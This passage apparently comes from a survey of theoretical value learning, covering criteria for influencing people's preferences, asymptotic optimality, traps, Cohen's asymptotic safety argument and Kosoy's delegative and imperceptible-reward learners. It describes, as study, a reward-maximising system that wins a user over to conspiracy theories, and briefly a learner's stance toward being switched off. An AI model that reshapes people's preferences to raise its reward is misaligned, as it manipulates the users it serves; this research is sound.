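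The criteria that favour washing here give bad results in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under the initial-reward criterion, a machine makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts criterion leads to the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the machine. The initial-reward criterion can also lock people into views they would otherwise outgrow.

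Looking only one step ahead encourages clickbait, which attracts attention now but reduces trust later. Looking further ahead can encourage a system to change what people want. In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if a recommender system won him over. The first push loses 100 in real-time reward and each later one gains 100, so winning him over gives a higher total reward over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for environments with two reward functions, predictable transitions and a change of mind that the person cannot reverse. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a machine that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always bring the change about.

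Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these results mainly by permitting very few actions. In Bob's case, both allow the machine only to do nothing. They can also rule out help that most people would welcome, such as therapy that changes how patients see themselves, if one of the possible selves would object.

Each of the three standards of value learning refers to a true reward, so none applies until someone has chosen among these criteria. The exception is a case without normative ambiguity, where a learner can be pragmatically reliable by following the policy that every possible self would choose. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of a case may not determine the right criterion. The same influence can look desirable if we keep all the numbers in Bob's example but change the situation they describe. The same equations might fit a teacher who gives a reluctant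 pupil a lasting love of music.

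## Irreversible actions and guarantees that hold only in the limit

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner knows the effects of its actions and is uncertain only about the reward. A learner that gathers evidence by acting may also have to discover those effects by trying actions, some of which it cannot undo. Researchers have mostly studied this problem for agents that observe their reward, so only the environment is unknown.

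### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for an agent in an unknown environment. Let h be the agent's history, the record of its actions, observations and rewards so far. V*(h) is the best value that any policy can achieve from there on, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy π. Both are weighted averages of future rewards between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class,

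V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history grows.

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, tends to zero. This standard allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

Both standards resemble pragmatic reliability, with the environment as the unknown instead of the reward. The agent must come to act well but doesn't have to identify the environment. For example, an agent that already earns the highest possible reward at every step doesn't need to learn what its other actions would do. One difference is that the shortfall compares the agent only with the best policy from its present situation, even if its own mistakes put it there.

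Lattimore and Hutter's main result is that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable deterministic environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent can go up, for a reward of 0.5, or down, for a reward of 0. Going down three times in a row loses 27 per cent of the achievable value, so a strongly optimal policy does this only finitely often. Let T be a time after which it never does so again. Now take a second environment that is identical except that three downs in a row after T unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the change. It gets a value of at most 0.5, while going down from any later point on would give 0.9³, or about 0.73.

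Under the weak standard, the agent can keep exploring at a decreasing rate. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps, so it explores for only a hundred or so of the first million steps. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. No computer could run it for the full class, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. If the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because a thorough test would take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

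*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) stresses that these impossibility results hold only for deterministic policies. An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, including those with random outcomes.

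### What the agent never tries

Leike also proves a result called *on-policy value convergence*. If a Bayesian agent gives the true environment positive prior probability, then for any policy π it follows, the difference between the predicted and true values of π tends to zero with probability 1. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent learns the value of policies it doesn't follow.

Take an agent that goes through one of two doors every day. The left door always pays 0.5. The right door pays either 1 every day or 0 every day, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of 5 per cent. With γ = 0.9, always going left is worth 0.5. Trying the right door once and then keeping to the better door is worth

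0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.9 · 0.5 ≈ 0.48,

so the agent goes left. The next day it has the same beliefs and makes the same choice. If the right door in fact pays 1, the agent loses 0.5 every day, although it predicts its own rewards perfectly.

Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect" and proved that, because of it, no Bayesian agent that maximises expected value under a fixed prior is asymptotically optimal for a class containing all computable environments. A value learner that relies on people's reactions has the same problem. It may predict exactly how people will rate its usual service and never discover that they would much prefer something else.

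### Traps

Exploring more would help if the agent could always go back. A *trap* is a situation that the agent can enter but not leave, with a permanent loss of value. Leike gives an example with two actions and two possible environments. In one environment, the first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, and the second leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In the other, the first action leads to hell and the second to heaven.

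| First move | Regret after 1,000 steps, first environment | Regret after 1,000 steps, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 1,000 |
| Second action | 1,000 | 0 |
| Coin toss (expected) | 500 | 500 |

The agent has no evidence before it moves, and no action is good in both environments, so the common-policy condition fails. Yet every policy in this example is strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent in hell has a shortfall of zero, because no other policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable when learning in environments where the agent can't go back.

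In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that learning algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. The usual theorems assume either that there are no traps or that the agent is reset after each episode. Neither assumption suits surgery or spacecraft control, unless the agent can learn in a simulation that captures everything that matters.

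Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for the weakest conditions under which learning is possible. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of recoverable environments, some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, though it may fall well below that average in between.

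To keep its average reward close to the best possible, the agent must also be able to recover quickly from bad moves. In a *value-stable* environment, an agent that makes k bad moves and then learns how the environment works can catch up with one that has acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. The probability of a larger loss has an upper bound that does not depend on the earlier moves. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for every countable class of value-stable environments, there is a policy whose average reward converges to the best possible in each of them. The class can include any environment with finitely many observable states in which some policy visits every state infinitely often.

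Another of their examples shows why speed matters. Action a always gives a reward of 1, and action b normally gives 0. In some of the possible environments, b starts to give 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken a. To rule these environments out, the agent has to keep running tests of b, each longer than the total time it has spent on a so far. Each test lowers its average reward to one half or less. If it stops testing, it fails in an environment where one more test would have led to the reward of 2.

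Leike shows that, under suitable discounting, an agent's average regret per step tends to zero if its expected shortfall tends to zero and its mistakes become ever easier to repair. Under ordinary geometric discounting, recovery must keep getting faster, because the planning horizon stays the same length over time.

Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker guarantee for environments that aren't recoverable. Under a similar stability condition, some policy achieves at least the long-run average reward that would still be available after the worst possible start. In the heaven and hell example, that average is 0, so the guarantee is empty.

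### Acting well without a world model

An agent can come close to asymptotic optimality without representing the environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent called AIQI that predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps after each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a small constant rate. They prove that, with probability 1, its shortfall from optimal performance eventually stays at or below any tolerance ε chosen in advance. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the proof requires a random action about once in 1,000 steps and predictions 66 steps ahead. Deterministic policies can't achieve any tolerance below 1/4.

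The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent gives the true hypothesis positive probability from the start. For AIQI, this requirement is circular because its hypotheses concern its own future rewards. The true hypothesis depends on how the agent will behave, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers queries about programs that can themselves query the device.

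AIQI may do badly if it has to learn from someone else's experience, because it would learn which actions worked best given that person's later behaviour. For example, if a novice driver always stalls on a steep road, that road will look slow in the records, even to a driver who would not stall.

The agent's random actions are also dangerous near traps. Suppose it has two actions and one of them is always fatal. If it acts randomly on one step in 1,000, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1 per cent. The guarantee still holds, because the shortfall is zero once the agent is in the trap.

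### Certainty and cosmic rays

Michael Cohen had proved that, under certain assumptions, a particular agent becomes harmless in the limit with probability 1. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen asked whether one could prove that an agent is safe for its entire lifetime, and argued that this is too much to ask even of a well-designed value learner:

1. Suppose the learner correctly understands what counts as evidence about the values that people would endorse on reflection.
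2. It can then learn almost any values, depending on what it observes. Some finite series of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead.
3. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory. With some positive probability they flip exactly the bits that make up this series.
4. The learner is therefore not safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

Cohen thinks the learner would presumably still be safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a rate low enough for a competent learner to handle. Cohen is also willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. The argument is meant to raise the question of what stronger goal than asymptotic safety designers could aim for.

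The argument is valid, but it rules out very little. If the series requires 1,000 particular bit flips, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that all of them occur is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. One commenter objected to the title for this reason. A theorem could still guarantee small regret with high probability by a given time, which is more than asymptotic safety offers. The commenter expected such guarantees to be possible in Markov decision processes, though probably not in general environments. Another commenter doubted that the danger would grow over time, since a learner with more data would probably need more false observations to change its beliefs.

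Traps are a better reason to want more than asymptotic safety, because a learner that becomes safe only at some unknown date may do irreparable harm before then. The commenters disagreed about how common such harm is. One suggested assuming a baseline policy that never strays so far from the best course that the learner couldn't recover in a limited time. Another replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The first answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. Neither offered evidence, and the frequency of such harm probably differs between tasks such as scheduling and surgery.

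### Delegating to an advisor

One commenter named Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* as a method that is safe "not just asymptotically". In each round the learner either acts or delegates to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the learner watches. The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be *sane*, which means that

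- the advisor never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, and
- in every state, the advisor takes some optimal action with a probability above a fixed ε.

The learner samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval, then samples again. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

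In the example of heaven and hell, neither action passes the test at first, so the learner delegates. A sane advisor takes the action that leads to heaven. This refutes the hypothesis that this action leads to hell, at no loss to the learner. The theorem about unavoidable regret no longer applies, because the advisor provides evidence about a trap before anyone enters it.

The learner can also outperform its advisor. If all actions are safe, even an advisor who chooses at random is sane, as long as ε is small enough. Always delegating to such an advisor would mean acting at random forever, but the learner uses what it observes to find the best action.

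Kosoy's bound, for regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and γ close enough to 1, is

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a repairable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its value and the bound on delegations rises tenfold.

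Unlike a guarantee in the limit, this one holds for a definite horizon and counts any value lost at the beginning. But with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only for horizons above 500 billion steps, even if C is 1. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, and the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states.

The learner depends heavily on the advisor's sanity, since it treats anything the advisor might do as safe. If the advisor takes a fatal action by mistake even once, the learner rules out every hypothesis under which a sane advisor would have avoided it. No advisor knows where all the traps are, either. A commenter on Cohen's post suggests judging the advisor's sanity by the advisor's beliefs about the environment instead of by the facts. The learner could then do as well as possible according to those beliefs. This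 is a weaker guarantee than doing well in the actual environment, but it may be the most the advisor could reasonably hope for.

### Learning the reward from the advisor

Kosoy's theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward of every state. In a related setting, *delegative inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner knows neither the reward nor the environment, and the advisor's actions are evidence about both. The advisor may make mistakes, but costly ones must be rare. Relative to the advisor's most likely action, the probability of any action a must be at most

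exp(β(Q(a) − V)),

where V is the best achievable value on a scale from 0 to 1 and Q(a) is the value after taking a. The advisor must also treat any corruption of the advice itself as a disaster to avoid.

Suppose a person can work, which earns 1, idle for a step, which earns 0, or press a button that ends all rewards forever. For a planning horizon of 100 steps, idling once loses about a hundredth of the value, and pressing the button loses all of it. If β is 100, the person idles at most about 37 per cent as often as they work, and presses the button at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as often. Without the learner, the person might earn only 73 per cent of the maximum. A learner that delegates to the person for a while sees which action they take most often, and can then take it every time.

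Under these conditions, the learner's regret tends to zero as the horizon t grows, if one of its hypotheses is true and β grows faster than t^(2/3). The second requirement is hard to meet because the advisor has to become more careful as the learner plans further ahead, and a real person's chance of making a fatal mistake does not shrink as a machine's horizon grows.

### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

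Even without traps, a learner may be unable to learn how to act. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with a good state worth 1, a bad state worth 0 and a starting state worth 1/2. One action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The learner can switch actions at any time, so no mistake is permanent, but it cannot learn which action is better because it always observes the same thing and never perceives its reward.

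After the first state, the two hypotheses always give opposite rewards. As in Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards, the learner therefore loses at least 1/2 per step on average under one of them. The difference between the hypotheses affects every choice here, whereas the difference between R1 and R2 at the two-door junction, which was also impossible to detect, didn't affect the choice of door.

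A reward can depend on things the agent never sees without causing this problem. In another of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. She does not see the people she helps, but someone could check on them. It would be different if she cared about a being whose condition had no effect on anything anyone could observe.

Kosoy addresses this by defining rewards in terms of observable consequences. An *instrumental state* gives the probability of each sequence of observations under every way of acting from now on. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same state and must have the same reward, which rules out the example with the good and bad states. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. Small changes to the state may change the reward only slightly, and the reward of a state that behaves like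 a lottery between two others must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function has an experiment that reveals the reward. The experiment is certain to end, and a bounded score for its outcome equals, on average, the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment and score of this kind define an instrumental reward function. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see each ball's colour but may not know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it has sorted them correctly until it weighs some.

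Experiments take time and can spoil what they measure. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them sets off the manipulators and ruins the work. The learner must therefore measure rarely. For environments with finitely many observable states, no traps, and experiments of limited expected length, Kosoy gives a policy whose regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1 − γ.

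The remedy excludes some things that people may care about. Someone might want an animal under anaesthetic not to suffer, even if its suffering would leave no trace. An instrumental reward function can't express this wish, because it must give the same value whether or not the animal suffers.

The learner's own destruction is another difficulty. If it observes nothing after its death, all situations in which it is dead are the same instrumental state and so have the same reward. A bodyguard robot would then have no reason to prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't. Death is also usually a trap, and the regret bound assumes there are no traps.

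In the discussion section of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy proposes combining the remedy with delegation. Rewards after the learner's death could then take any value, and the learner would rely on the advisor's actions to judge when sacrificing itself is worthwhile. If the advisor acted to switch the learner off, and some permitted reward function favoured this, the learner would help. While the learner is alive, its rewards would still have to depend on observable consequences, and it would need a known safe way to measure them. Kosoy thinks a regret bound is plausible under such assumptions but leaves the proof to future work.
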